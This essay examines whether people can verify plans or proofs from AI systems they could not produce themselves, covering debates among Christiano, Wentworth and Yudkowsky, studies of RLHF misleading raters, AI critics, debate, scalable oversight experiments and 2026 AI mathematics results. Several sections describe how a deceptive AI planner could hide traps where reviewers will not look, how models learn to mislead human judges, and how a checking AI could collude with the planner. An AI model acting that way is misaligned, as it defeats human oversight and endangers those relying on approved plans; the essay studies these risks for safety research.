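One commenter added that checking can never be harder than solving if people are free to choose what counts as a proof, because the proof can be a blank page and the checker can solve the problem from scratch. That is correct, but it requires trusting the program that solves the problem. In the Pythagorean case, solving the problem again took much less computation than checking the proof, but checking the proof let people trust a much simpler program instead of the solver.

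Christiano replied that a checker doesn't have to judge every possible answer. For example, suppose they ask for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. If the pile is 6.0000001 inches tall, checking it would take very precise instruments and perhaps a philosophical definition of "tall", but the checker can just ask for more sand. Similarly, someone who asks for a program that halts can reject one that searches for a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic, because nobody can tell by looking whether it will ever find one. Wentworth answered that this is less reassuring when whoever produces the answer is looking for cases that will fool the checker, since those cases wouldn't look unclear.

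Even with an honest planner, rejecting whatever is unclear can rule out every useful plan. Someone who wants a program that halts can reject nearly all such programs, because many that obviously halt would serve just as well. But if every plan powerful enough to end the acute risk period is unclear, the checker will reject them all, leaving people protected from bad plans but without a plan to end that period. Christiano's reply therefore works best for tasks with many good solutions, at least some of them easy to follow.

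### Knowing what to look for

Wentworth's more practical objection is that people often don't know what to check. He holds that expertise in most fields consists largely of knowing which questions to ask and what to pay attention to, so judging the work requires much of the same expertise as doing it. A manager who cannot program may see that an application runs but not think to ask how easily another programmer could change it later.

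Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, says he could research almost any object in his house in depth and usually find that it was bad in some way he hadn't noticed. One example, from the comments, is the arrangement of a chair, desk and screen. People adjust their necks to see the screen without noticing the awkward angle, and when their necks hurt hours later they have to work out why. Manufacturers have little reason to fix faults that buyers overlook. Wentworth expects people who delegate alignment research to AI to get work with similarly unnoticed flaws, which could be fatal.

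Several commenters disagreed. One pointed out that it is easier to check that a chair is comfortable, a bottle is watertight or a pepper grinder works than to make any of them. Another objected that Wentworth was arguing against the claim that checking is *easy*, when the claim that matters is that checking is *easier than finding*. A buyer may miss a refrigerator's faults, but building a better one from scratch would still be far harder than inspecting the first.

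The commenter means that checking takes less effort than finding (C < F), while Wentworth's household examples mostly show that checking takes more effort than a shopper will spend (C > B). Both can be true. If noticing every flaw in a refrigerator takes a month and designing a better one takes ten years, checking is far easier than finding but still more than a shopper will do. A planner is useful only when C is no more than B, so showing that C is less than F isn't enough. Wentworth adds that one uncheckable property is enough to cause trouble. If people's survival depends on an AI system having that property, being able to check everything else about the system won't save them.

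He also claims that most real problems lie outside NP, and gives choosing a refrigerator as an example. He says he couldn't confirm that one model was best for him even if an AI gave him a supposed proof, because he doesn't understand his long-term values well enough to check the proof's assumptions about them. A commenter replied that this isn't yet a computational problem, hard or otherwise, because nobody has stated precisely what would count as the best refrigerator. That seems right, so the distinction between P and NP neither supports nor undermines the case for checking plans whose goals people can't define.

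People can often make checking easier by preparing for it. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Jason Wei points out that a competition maths answer is trivial to check with the answer key, and that a good set of test cases can save people from tediously reading the code. But he also lists tasks where a solution takes longer to check than to propose. A person can write "Eat only bison and broccoli" in seconds, but finding out whether the diet is good for people would take years.

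Preparing to check a plan can take more effort than making the plan. In another discussion, Christiano wrote that recognising a good cipher is clearly easier than inventing one, and that recognising an attack is easier than coming up with it. A commenter answered with the example of AES, a cipher widely believed to be secure. Before anyone could judge a cipher like AES, researchers had to discover the attacks it would need to resist. The commenter guesses that designing AES with this knowledge took perhaps a tenth of the effort of acquiring it. Nobody has proved that AES is secure, and the commenter argues that if people did learn to recognise a secure cipher with certainty, finding one would be trivial by comparison.

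The two sides measure effort from different starting points. If learning to judge ciphers takes ten units of effort and designing one takes one more, a finished design saves a beginner one unit out of eleven, or about 9%. It saves someone who can already judge ciphers all the remaining work except the check. A planner is therefore most useful in fields that already have good tests. Cryptographers have decades of experience with attacks, but alignment researchers don't yet agree on how to recognise a good solution. A planner could also propose new tests, but people would have to check those too.

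### Inspection, trial and certificate

Much of this disagreement comes from treating checking as a single activity. People can *inspect* a plan by reading it and thinking through its effects. They can *try* all or part of it and see what happens. They can also use a *certificate*, which may be a formal proof or, more loosely, an explanation whose steps they can confirm one at a time.

Yudkowsky's air conditioner example, item 36 of MIRI's list, is about inspection. He states the conditions more explicitly in an earlier version, *Cognitive uncontainability* (2015), where he imagines people in the eleventh century who want to cool a house. He writes that they would understand a plan to run cold river water over nearby surfaces, but would not recognise a sketch of an air conditioner as a smart solution if they saw it "without running the air conditioner or explaining how it worked". Under that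 condition they have neither a trial nor a certificate, and can check the plan only by inspection.

If medieval readers had the machine in front of them, they could test it by switching it on. Without the machine, they could learn the principle in stages from a patient teacher. They already know that wet skin feels cold in the wind, and they could test that liquids draw heat from their surroundings as they evaporate. Learning enough to follow the whole design might take months, whereas people took until the twentieth century to invent the machine. The example therefore counts against the claim once someone is allowed to explain the design. Medieval readers still couldn't have built the machine, because they had no compressor or electricity, but that is a problem with carrying out the plan rather than checking it.

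Trial has a serious weakness, since it shows only the effects that people notice while they are looking. Around 1930, manufacturers of refrigerators and air conditioners adopted chlorofluorocarbons as coolants because they seemed safer than the poisonous or flammable gases then in use. People who switched on these machines could confirm that they worked and that nobody in the room came to any harm, but they had no way to learn from this that the escaping gas could destroy the ozone layer. Chemists did not warn of that danger until 1974.

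Certificates can be far more reliable, but only for the statement they prove. A formal proof that a program meets its specification is no help if the specification leaves out something important. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* makes the related complaint that writing down exactly what a program should do, in a language a proof checker can use, is often at least as much work as writing the program. Informal explanations avoid this problem, but people can find them convincing when they are wrong. Alfred Kempe made an honest mistake in his proof of the four colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians generally accepted the proof for eleven years before one of them found the flaw.

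People usually combine these methods. A drug company explains why a new medicine should work, regulators read the explanation, and patients take the medicine in trials before doctors prescribe it widely. Each method can catch mistakes that the others miss. Christiano's examples also combine them, which is one reason they make checking look easy.

### When nobody can try the plan first

Engineers rely heavily on trials, but an irreversible plan can't be fully tested without carrying it out, and if it fails there may be nobody left to learn from the result. In item 3 of MIRI's list, Yudkowsky argues that people can learn from weaker AI systems whose failures won't kill them, but can't correct a sufficiently catastrophic mistake after it happens. He thinks most of the danger comes from this.

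An engineer with 45 years of experience raised a practical version of the same worry in the comments on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*. His designs rarely behave as he expects in the real world. Most need quick repairs and some have to be abandoned, which is unacceptable for a project that must work the first time. He also listed technologies, including zeppelins and hydrogenated vegetable oil, that people recognized as bad ideas only after companies had built and sold them, in some cases decades later.

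In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano agrees that people must get alignment right on the first critical try. He rejects the further claim that they can learn nothing from experiments and failures before then, and thinks Yudkowsky often fails to separate the two. For example, researchers can study small models of ways alignment might fail. People can similarly test parts of a plan, run it in one town or start with steps they can reverse.

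How much this helps depends on how well tests of the parts predict whether the whole will work. Wentworth describes an expensive project that a company can run only once, with a product that works only if all 100 workers do their jobs correctly. If each part independently has a 99% chance of working, the chance that they all work is only about 37%. For the product to be 90% likely to work, each part's failure rate would have to be about one in 950. The workers can reach that rate through repeated testing when the parts are cheap and fail independently. But tests of separate parts won't reveal a fault that appears only when all the parts run together. In a plan that affects the whole world at once, people would have to find such faults by inspection or rule them out with a certificate.

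## Can humans check a plan whose author may be deceiving them?

Faults that appear only when all parts of a plan run together are hard to find even with the author's help, and an untrusted author may be hiding them instead. Yudkowsky's item 30 depends heavily on this possibility.

### Mistakes and traps

A commenter on the published conversation between Ngo and Yudkowsky imagined asking an AI for a "nanobot plan", a design for microscopic machines, and getting back a booby trap that looks like one. The commenter saw two ways for people to protect themselves. They could make sure that the AI is really trying to design nanobots, which would mean solving the whole alignment problem. Or they could thoroughly understand the plan once they saw it, even though they weren't clever enough to devise it. The commenter doubted that anyone could be confident enough in their ability to tell real plans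 from traps.

Checking the finished plan also doesn't constrain what the AI does while writing it. The same commenter argued that only something like an agent can produce a plan that needs new insights, because it has to choose what to read, set itself subgoals and notice when it is stuck. Its subgoals might be harmless, like reading an article on boron chemistry, or harmful, like seizing more computers to understand boron chemistry better. The commenter knew of no way to guarantee that a powerful AI would pursue only harmless ones. Someone else replied that in a more typical failure, the AI sets no trap and does exactly what people asked, but they asked for the wrong thing.

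Honest authors can mislead careful readers too, as Kempe did in 1879 with his flawed proof of the four colour theorem. His method was to free a colour for a country by swapping two colours along a connected chain of other countries. In the hardest case, where the country has five neighbours, he made two such swaps at once. In 1890 Percy Heawood drew a map on which the first swap spoils the second. Kempe had hidden nothing, but his readers had no special reason to suspect that step. Once Heawood had published his map, any mathematician could confirm the flaw by following the swaps. The theorem itself was true, though nobody proved it until 1976.

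A hostile author can do much better than Kempe at getting a bad proof accepted. Suppose a plan has 1,000 steps and reviewers have time to closely examine 200, chosen at random. If an honest author has made ten mistakes, the reviewers have about an 89% chance of examining at least one. A hostile author needs only one trap, and the reviewers have a 20% chance of examining it. If the author can predict which steps they will examine, he can put the trap elsewhere, and the chance falls to zero. Choosing steps unpredictably keeps the chance at 20%, but the reviewers would have to examine about 890 steps to raise it to 89%.

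Trials can also miss sabotage. A pump with a bad seal leaks whether or not an inspector is present, but a saboteur can arrange for it to start leaking a year after the inspection.

Christiano thinks people overestimate how often deception is easier. He has argued that someone who tries their hardest to make hardware that others will think is useful will typically end up making useful hardware. Useless hardware that passes every test is also possible, he says, but apparently much harder to make. That seems right for a computer chip, which buyers can run for months. Another commenter named fields where it seems wrong, including espionage, fraud and corruption, and expected checking the work there to be at least as hard as doing it. A plan that people must approve before trying it leaves more opportunity for deception than a chip does.

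### The counting argument

In 2022, Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, proposed that people could build an AI just capable and safe enough to do alignment research and use its work to find better methods, rather than having to solve alignment once and for all. LessWrong commenters on his post, *A minimal viable product for alignment*, soon began discussing whether people could tell good proposals from bad ones.

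An early objection was that any process that selects proposals because they look promising to a reviewer also selects proposals that fool the reviewer. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people aim at it. Another commenter put numbers on the problem:

- There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible strings of 10,000 bits, and perhaps 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them are coherent English.
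- Of these, 2²⁰⁰ are alignment proposals that look promising to a human reviewer.
- Of the promising ones, 2¹⁰⁰ are correct and would result in an aligned AI.

If 2²⁰⁰ proposals look promising and 2¹⁰⁰ of those are correct, a system that picks among them at random has a 2⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of picking a correct one, or about one in 1.3 × 10³⁰. Each bit of selection halves the number of candidates, so the system needs another 100 bits of selection for correctness. The commenter argued that selecting more strongly for proposals that look promising cannot supply those bits, though something else might.

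Someone asked whether those 2²⁰⁰ proposals would survive a serious review, such as a week of Christiano's time, or only a quick look during training. The reply was that fewer would survive longer reviews. Perhaps 2³⁰⁰ proposals would pass in a training loop, 2²⁵⁰ after Christiano had thought for a day, 2²⁰⁰ after a month and 2¹⁵⁰ after five years. Even after five years, a proposal picked at random from those that passed would have about one chance in a quadrillion of being correct.

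All these figures are invented, but the argument requires only that the ratio be very large. Another participant gave a general reason to expect this. Among the ten-page documents that a given reviewer, with or without assistance, would consider good alignment proposals, the ones that are actually good must also meet a further, complicated condition. In a space with so many dimensions, such a condition shrinks the number of candidates exponentially.

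Christiano replied that the same argument applies equally to human authors. If it worked, almost everything people wrote when trying to produce good-looking alignment research would be persuasive and wrong. He found this partly true, but thought people would get much better estimates by imagining they had delegated the work to sociopathic humans. He thought fooling a reviewer was obviously easier when the review was short. When the review was long and well-informed critics were pointing out holes, he expected that doing good work would soon become easier than faking it, though this depended on the kind of work.

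His objection to the counting is sound. The fraction 2⁻¹⁰⁰ is the success rate of picking blindly among convincing proposals, which no real author does. For example, there are 9 × 10¹⁹ twenty-digit numbers, and most people would accept nearly any of them as the product of two ten-digit numbers if they didn't check. That is no reason to distrust software that multiplies exactly, because it always gives the right answer. To know how likely a proposal is to be correct, people need to know how its author chose it.

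One commenter in the discussion replied that people who write their own proposals can observe some of their own thinking, so they can trust the process as well as the result. They can pass some of this trust on to readers by explaining their thinking clearly, because a whole train of thought is harder for a human to fake than a conclusion. The commenter argued that an AI's thinking may be very unlike a human's, in which case inventing a line of reasoning that people can follow would be easier for it than reasoning that way from the start. Another participant added that people who evaluate a colleague's proposal rely on the colleague's good intentions, even if they don't notice it. Human proposals may contain honest mistakes, but nobody is likely to have selected them for looking secure while being insecure.

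This preserves the worry but gives up the argument based on counting. The danger comes instead from ignorance about the planner's motives and methods, and a reviewer who relies on knowing them is no longer checking only the plan. Christiano wanted the argument to account for the quality of the review. He thought it was obviously wrong to claim that evaluating is no easier than generating until people are almost perfect at evaluating. The other side agreed that this was a central point of disagreement but did not pursue it further.

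One commenter suggested training an AI to imitate existing alignment research instead of selecting for approval. Its proposals would resemble those of human researchers, most of whom are trying to be right. The commenter thought this could speed up research substantially and leave reviewers no worse off, although the AI might still acquire aims of its own. But an AI that only imitates human researchers is less likely to produce a plan that people could never have found.

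Selection for approval can mislead reviewers even if no AI intends to deceive them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that human raters approve of. They asked people to judge a model's answers to programming problems and to questions about long passages, usually allowing three to ten minutes for each. After the training, the model was better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. People's rate of accepting wrong answers rose by 24.1% for the questions and 18.3% for the programs. The models were older and the judges were hurried, so the figures are weak evidence about today's error rates, but the study did find the effect that the early objection predicted.

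Yudkowsky has used a hypothetical essay contest to make the same point about training. A foundation invites essays on what it is getting wrong about AI, and its judges keep giving the prize to whoever says the danger is even smaller than the foundation believes. An AI trained on those judgments would learn to reassure the judges.

### What an approval is worth

How far people can trust an approved plan depends on how many of the submitted plans are sound, how often reviewers pass sound ones and how often they pass flawed ones. If these three rates are s, a and f, the chance that an approved plan is sound is

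**sa / (sa + (1 − s)f).**

Suppose a planner submits 1,000 plans, of which 100 are sound. Reviewers approve 90% of the sound plans and only 5% of the flawed ones. That makes 90 sound plans and 45 flawed ones, so two-thirds of the approved plans are sound. If the planner can get half of its flawed plans past the reviewers, they approve 450 flawed plans, and only one-sixth of the approved plans are sound. The table shows variations on the same 1,000 plans.

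| Review | Sound plans approved | Flawed plans approved | Chance that an approved plan is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| One panel passes 90% of sound and 5% of flawed plans | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| The planner gets half its flawed plans past the panel | 90 | 450 | 17% |
| Two such panels must both approve, and they err independently | 81 | about 2 | 97% |
| Two such panels must both approve, but the same flawed plans fool both | 81 | 45 | 64% |
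| One very strict panel passes 10% of sound and 0.01% of flawed plans | 10 | about 0.1 | 99% |

A second panel helps a great deal against scattered mistakes, but it doesn't help against an author who has found a weakness that both panels share. In that case it does slight harm, because it rejects some sound plans.

Stricter review looks more promising. In the discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment*, Leike noted that accepting bad proposals matters much more than rejecting good ones, because people can use more computing power to generate more proposals. In the example, the strict panel rejects 90 sound plans and still does better than any other arrangement. If reviewers accepted sound plans at the original rate and wanted to be 99% sure that an approved plan was sound, they could approve at most about one in a thousand flawed plans.

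But asking the planner to try again gives it another chance to get a flawed plan approved. If every flawed plan has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of twenty gets through is about 64%. A planner that learns from each rejection will do better. Christiano's advice to send back anything unclear or borderline therefore needs a limit on the number of attempts or a review that the planner can't learn from.

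The false acceptance rate, f, is the hardest rate to estimate. A laboratory can measure how often its reviewers miss honest engineers' mistakes, but it can infer little from this about how often they would miss flaws designed to get past them. The planner's record doesn't settle the matter either, because a planner that submitted 1,000 sound plans for minor projects and then one trap would have a perfect record until the trap.

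### Giving the reviewers an AI of their own

Leike agreed in the 2022 discussion that unaided humans will eventually find it very difficult to distinguish AI proposals that are good from those that only look good. He thought they probably couldn't avoid accepting some bad ones, though he wasn't certain that this would already be a problem with the first AI systems capable of useful alignment research. He proposes having other AI systems help with the review.

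The idea rests on the principle that evaluation is easier than generation, which Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, considers very general. Spectators can see who is winning a match they could never play in, and buyers can choose a smartphone without being able to build one. He admits exceptions, notably in cryptography, where encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption. His main example is a large program written by an AI, which people would struggle to evaluate because it may contain many subtle bugs. But if a second AI points to a line and gives an input that makes the program fail there, a person can check that claim far more easily than they could have found the bug.

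Leike arranges tasks in levels. Level one contains tasks people can reliably evaluate alone, such as confirming a bug that somebody has pointed out. People can use these judgments to train an assistant that finds bugs. Level two contains tasks people can evaluate with that assistant's help, such as writing a whole program. An assistant for level two can then help with level three, and so on. Sometimes showing that a bug exists takes a complicated test, and people may then need another assistant to look for mistakes in the test.

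Level two would yield every proposal that has no flaw people could confirm if somebody pointed it out. That is a high standard, but a proposal could still have a flaw that nobody finds, or one that people can't recognise even after hearing the explanation.

Christiano and Wentworth disagree about how common the second kind is. Christiano accepts that an attacker has an advantage in hiding a flaw, since they can concentrate on one spot while the defender must cover everything. But he thinks a correct claim that a program has a security hole is usually easy to verify, and he would be more impressed by an example where it wasn't. Wentworth answered that people wouldn't normally notice such examples even if they were common, so the lack of them is weak evidence. He pointed to juries, which he considers wildly unreliable, as a sign that people often can't confirm a flaw in an argument even after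 a lawyer has explained it. A commenter replied that juries may be unreliable for other reasons. Kempe's proof supports Christiano, because its flaw took eleven years to find but very little time to confirm.

Flaws that nobody finds are a more serious difficulty. One commenter described a loop in which the AI reports a specific problem, people fix it, and the AI reports another. People can check each report, but they ultimately want good reason to believe that no problems remain, and none of the reports gives them that. In the discussion of Leike's proposal, someone asked how people would know when it was safe to stop looking for hidden flaws and press the run button.

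A critic's silence can be evidence that a plan is sound if the critic usually reports flaws when they exist. The first panel approved 90 sound plans and 45 flawed ones. If a critic exposes 90% of the flawed plans, four or five of them remain, and 95% of the plans still approved are sound. If the planner has chosen flaws that this critic tends to miss, so that the critic exposes only 10% of the flawed plans, about 40 remain and the figure is 69%. People can confirm each flaw a critic reports, but they have to trust that it hasn't left any out.

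AI help with the review also makes "humans" ambiguous in the claim that any plan humans can verify is one they could already have carried out unaided. If the word means people working alone, the claim doesn't cover review with AI critics, so it is no objection to Leike's proposal. If it means people working with AI critics, the claim becomes very implausible, because people working alone would have to be able to do whatever such a team can approve. Leike makes the more modest claim that people with AI assistants are better at evaluating proposals than at generating them. A defender of item 30 can accept all this and still ask why anyone should trust the critics.

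### Experiments with critics and debate

Leike wants to build AI critics and measure how well they work, but nobody knows the right answers for the tasks that matter most. He recommends a method he credits to a colleague. The experimenter takes a real question and a real AI answer, then makes a second version of the answer with a subtle flaw. Each evaluator sees one version, chosen at random, and looks for a flaw. Some evaluators work alone and others have an AI assistant. Because the experimenter knows where the flaw is, they can measure how much the assistant helps by comparing the two groups.

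Leike's team tried this with summaries of texts. Some of the summaries came from an AI, some from people, and some from people who had deliberately included a subtle flaw. Evaluators who could read AI-written critiques found more flaws in all three kinds. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (William Saunders and colleagues, 2022) reports an increase of about 50%. Leike still called the effect fairly subtle and hoped for stronger ones later. If people working alone found 40% of the flaws in a plan, a 50% increase would bring them to 60%.

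One member of Leike's audience objected that an assistant might learn to spot traces of the alteration without understanding why the altered answer was wrong. Another said the planted flaws looked easier to find than the AI's own, and Leike agreed that people may plant flaws that aren't very hard to find. The method measures how well a critic catches flaws that experimenters think of, so it will overestimate the critic's value against a planner whose flaws are harder to find.

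In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers, and a person who knows less than either of them decides who is right. An audience member at Leike's talk said he often does this with physicists. He can't follow their claims about quantum gravity, but he learns a lot by getting two of them to argue with each other.

Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Two AI debaters could read a story that the judge could not see. One argued for the correct answer to a question about the story and the other for a wrong answer, and both could quote passages that software had confirmed as genuine. Human judges chose correctly 88% of the time with a debate and 60% without one. AI judges chose correctly 76% of the time with a debate and 48% without one. When the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, the judges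 became more accurate, which suggests that the extra skill helped the honest side more than the dishonest one.

The set-up helped the judges in ways that a review of plans would not. One of the two answers was always right, someone always argued for it, and a quotation from the story could often settle the question. Even a 12% error rate is high when most plans are bad. If judges approved 12% of bad plans and rejected 12% of sound ones, and one plan in ten was sound, only about 45% of the approved plans would be sound.

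A dishonest debater can also break a false claim into so many smaller claims that nobody can tell which of them are false. The story questions gave little chance to use this strategy. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is wrong and still be unable to point to the error. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras propose a form of debate that makes this strategy harder to use. One AI, the prover, breaks the claim into parts, and another, the estimator, says how likely each part is to be true. Small doubts about many parts can add up to a large doubt about the whole, as with the 100 workers in Wentworth's example, so the estimator can reject an argument without locating the error.

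An honest debater can provably win this kind of debate without much more computing power than its opponent if the argument is stable, meaning that very small changes in the estimates don't change the conclusion. Long arguments whose conclusion depends on every step fail this condition, and so might a complicated plan that works only if all its parts do. The result is also purely mathematical, so it doesn't show that people judge the individual parts correctly or that training would produce debaters that play well.

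In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels, David Baek, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark studied how well oversight works as the AI under review gets stronger. They had AI systems of different strengths play four games in which a weaker overseer tries to keep a stronger opponent from deceiving it or getting past it. They rated the systems on a scale like the one used in chess, where a player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to score about 9%. They then used the results to estimate how often a chain of overseers would succeed, with each trusted AI checking a slightly stronger one that becomes the next overseer. For a total gap of 400 points, the estimated success rate was 51.7% in debate, 13.5% in the party game Mafia, 10.0% in finding backdoors that the opponent had hidden in code, and 9.4% in a war game. The rates were lower for larger gaps.

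Of the four games, finding hidden backdoors is the most like checking a plan for a hidden trap, and the chain of overseers failed at it nine times in ten. The games are small, the overseers were AI systems rather than people, and better methods might raise the success rates. But oversight worked better in debate than in the other games, so AI-assisted review shouldn't be judged by debate results alone.

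Yudkowsky dislikes the idea of such chains. He has compared one proposal to people with an IQ of 60 controlling people with an IQ of 80, who control people with an IQ of 100, and so on up to 140. The proposal's author replied that the chain depends on trust rather than control. If each AI is honest and only slightly weaker than its successor, it can make sure its successor is honest too, so the hard part for humans is getting the first one right.

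### When the critic sides with the planner

A good critic can become useless if people train the planner against it. Suppose half of 100 candidate planners are deceptive, and a critic flags 80% of the deceptive ones and 10% of the honest ones. If people discard every flagged planner, 45 honest and 10 deceptive ones remain, so 82% of the remaining planners are honest. If they instead train all 100 until the critic flags none, the deceptive ones may only have learned to avoid being flagged, and half of the planners could still be deceptive. In a discussion of AI that does alignment research, one participant recommended keeping some tests out of training for this reason. Another warned that repeatedly discarding planners and adjusting the training also selects for planners that evade the tests, only more slowly.

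In item 35 of MIRI's list, Yudkowsky objects that an AI checking a plan may not want to expose the AI that wrote it. He argues that sufficiently intelligent AI systems can probably act as a single agent, even when people think they are playing the systems off against each other. In his example, one AI designs nanotechnology and secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, while the AI that checks its designs secretly wants paperclips. The designer could commit to giving half the universe to any checker that lets its design through, even without knowing what the checker wants. The checker would have to confirm the commitment, perhaps by reasoning about the designer's code, which Yudkowsky thinks is beyond human-level intelligences. In another version, which doesn't require such reasoning, the designer hides in its plan the code for a new superintelligence that will divide the universe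 between the two, and only the checker is clever enough to see it.

A bargain like this works only if both systems want something more than they want to do their jobs, the checker finds the offer credible, and no other checker reports the flaw. People can make the last condition harder to meet by using more checkers. If ten critics each have an independent 90% chance of keeping quiet, there is a 65% chance that at least one reports the flaw. But ten copies of the same model are likely to decide alike, and then the chance could be as low as 10%.

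In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano objects that Yudkowsky focuses too much on AI systems' incentives. He says that realistic approaches mostly don't rely on a critic's incentives, and that developers can use training to search for a critic that raises compelling objections to other systems' proposals, then keep the one that does. He adds that Yudkowsky's position requires both that AI systems will cooperate against people and that training can't produce critics that work as a check.

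In this kind of training, developers can reward a critic only for exposing flaws that they or another critic eventually recognise, such as planted flaws or mistakes that later come to light. Leike describes a related worry, that an AI assistant may understand better than its trainers which tasks they can evaluate, behave well on those, and do whatever it likes on the others. He regards knowing when to trust the assistant as a core open problem, and said he didn't know how people would reliably tell which of his levels a task belongs to.

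## Have people already verified AI results they could not have produced?

The combination lock is an invented counterexample to the claim, but AI results in mathematics may provide real ones. In 2026, AI systems solved mathematical problems that had been open for years, and people have confirmed some of the solutions. The confirmed solutions count against the claim only if people couldn't have found them in any realistic time. That is hard to show, since some problems stay open only because nobody works on them. The best evidence that people couldn't have found a solution is a record of capable people trying and failing.

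Mathematical results are a simpler case than plans because nobody has to carry out a proof. They show only whether people can check what they couldn't find themselves.

### How a proof assistant works

A *proof assistant* is a program that checks mathematical arguments written in a formal language. In Lean, a widely used one, the author writes definitions, the theorem and a proof. A small part of Lean called the kernel checks that each step of the proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, and rejects the proof if any step fails. Lean lets authors mark an unfinished step with the word "sorry", but a finished proof may not contain that word or add assumptions of its own. The check doesn't depend on how the author found the proof or whether the author is honest. Lean is ordinary software rather than AI, so people who rely on it are still checking without AI help.

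Lean doesn't check whether the formal statement means what its readers think it means. In its standard library, 1 divided by 0 equals 0, so that division is defined for all numbers, and 3 minus 5 equals 0 in the natural numbers. Someone who forgets these conventions can write a statement that looks right but is much easier to prove than the one they had in mind. To rule that out, people have to read the statement and every definition it uses.

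Mathematics is the most favourable case for checking work by an untrusted author. The reader has to understand the formal statement of the theorem, which may be a few lines long, but can leave a million lines of proof to the proof assistant's kernel, the small program that checks each step. If the statement correctly expresses the intended theorem, the chance of accepting a false result is close to zero, even when the author is trying to cheat.

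The certificate can take a great deal of work to write, though. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, describes an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model that settled a well-known conjecture about distances between points. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof cites a deep result that nobody had yet formalised.

### The Erdős problems

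Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester keeps a catalogue of 1,217 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, 652 of which were unsolved in the summer of 2026. Many of the problems had received little attention and turned out to be easy once someone made a modest effort, so an AI that solves an Erdős problem may have done only what a person could have done in an afternoon.

Epoch AI therefore asked Bloom to pick the open problems that he considered both difficult and mathematically significant. He chose 68, including only problems whose solution by a human would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. An AI must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. Google's Formal Conjectures project had already translated 50 of the statements into Lean, and Epoch had an AI translate the other 18. Epoch's staff reviewed these but say that they are not Lean experts and that errors may remain.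 Epoch checks the proofs with a program designed to withstand deliberate attempts to cheat.

Epoch gave five AI models one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other models solved none. It disproved one conjecture in 15 hours for $218 and proved another in 16 hours for $247. In less systematic attempts with larger budgets, it solved three more. Each solution cost at most $1,384, but all the attempts cost over $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 per problem solved. Most of the other 63 problems got two to five attempts, all unsuccessful.

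The five solutions are evidence against the slogan to the extent that people had seriously tried to solve those problems. They certainly had for problem 1, which Erdős once described as perhaps his first serious problem. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different total, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest of n such numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Mathematicians had been proving weaker versions since the 1950s. Astra disproved the conjecture in two of its four attempts.

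### Answers that a program can test

For some problems, a program can test a proposed answer directly, without a formal proof. Epoch AI's *Open Problems* is a collection of unsolved research questions of this kind, each with a program written to check its solutions. If the program accepts an AI's answer, a mathematician confirms the answer before Epoch adds it to its headline count.

One of these problems comes from a 2019 paper by the mathematicians Will Brian and Paul Larson. According to Human Progress' *First AI Solution on FrontierMath Open Problems*, which reprints Epoch's announcement, they couldn't solve it then or in several later attempts, but an AI now has. Brian had rated it only "moderately interesting", so it probably attracted less effort than a famous problem would have.

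People can check some algorithms in a similar way. The usual method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices (grids of numbers) takes 64 multiplications. From 1969, the best method that could be reused on larger matrices took 49. In 2025 AlphaEvolve, an AI system from Google DeepMind, found one that takes 48 when the entries are complex numbers. Specialists had failed to find such a method for more than fifty years, but a patient person could check it by hand by expanding the formulas and confirming that they give the 16 entries of the correct answer.

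### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published a much larger set of results from an unreleased model. The set contained 722 manuscripts on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems the model had attempted. In *On mass-produced math* (2026), Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 and solutions to special cases of another 27%. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that a result took, on average, about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service.

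About 42% of the main results came with a complete Lean proof. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. People must check the other 58% by reading the manuscripts, and OpenAI warned that some of the results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

Readers soon found errors in the manuscripts. OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 a day after releasing them because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, and Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* lists problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations among the reasons. These 17 manuscripts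 are 2.4% of the total, but the share with faults could be higher because this counts only those found within days.

Mistakes can spread further when manuscripts depend on each other. For example, one 62-page manuscript claims that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. Its proof relies on two other new results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote. Someone who checks all 62 pages and finds no mistakes still won't know whether the theorem is true.

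By late November, mathematicians had read only some of the rest. In Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects that most of the results are correct or fixable and that some of the proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. Checking manuscripts like these may take more work than any mathematician is willing to do, even if the proofs are correct and nobody else would have found them.

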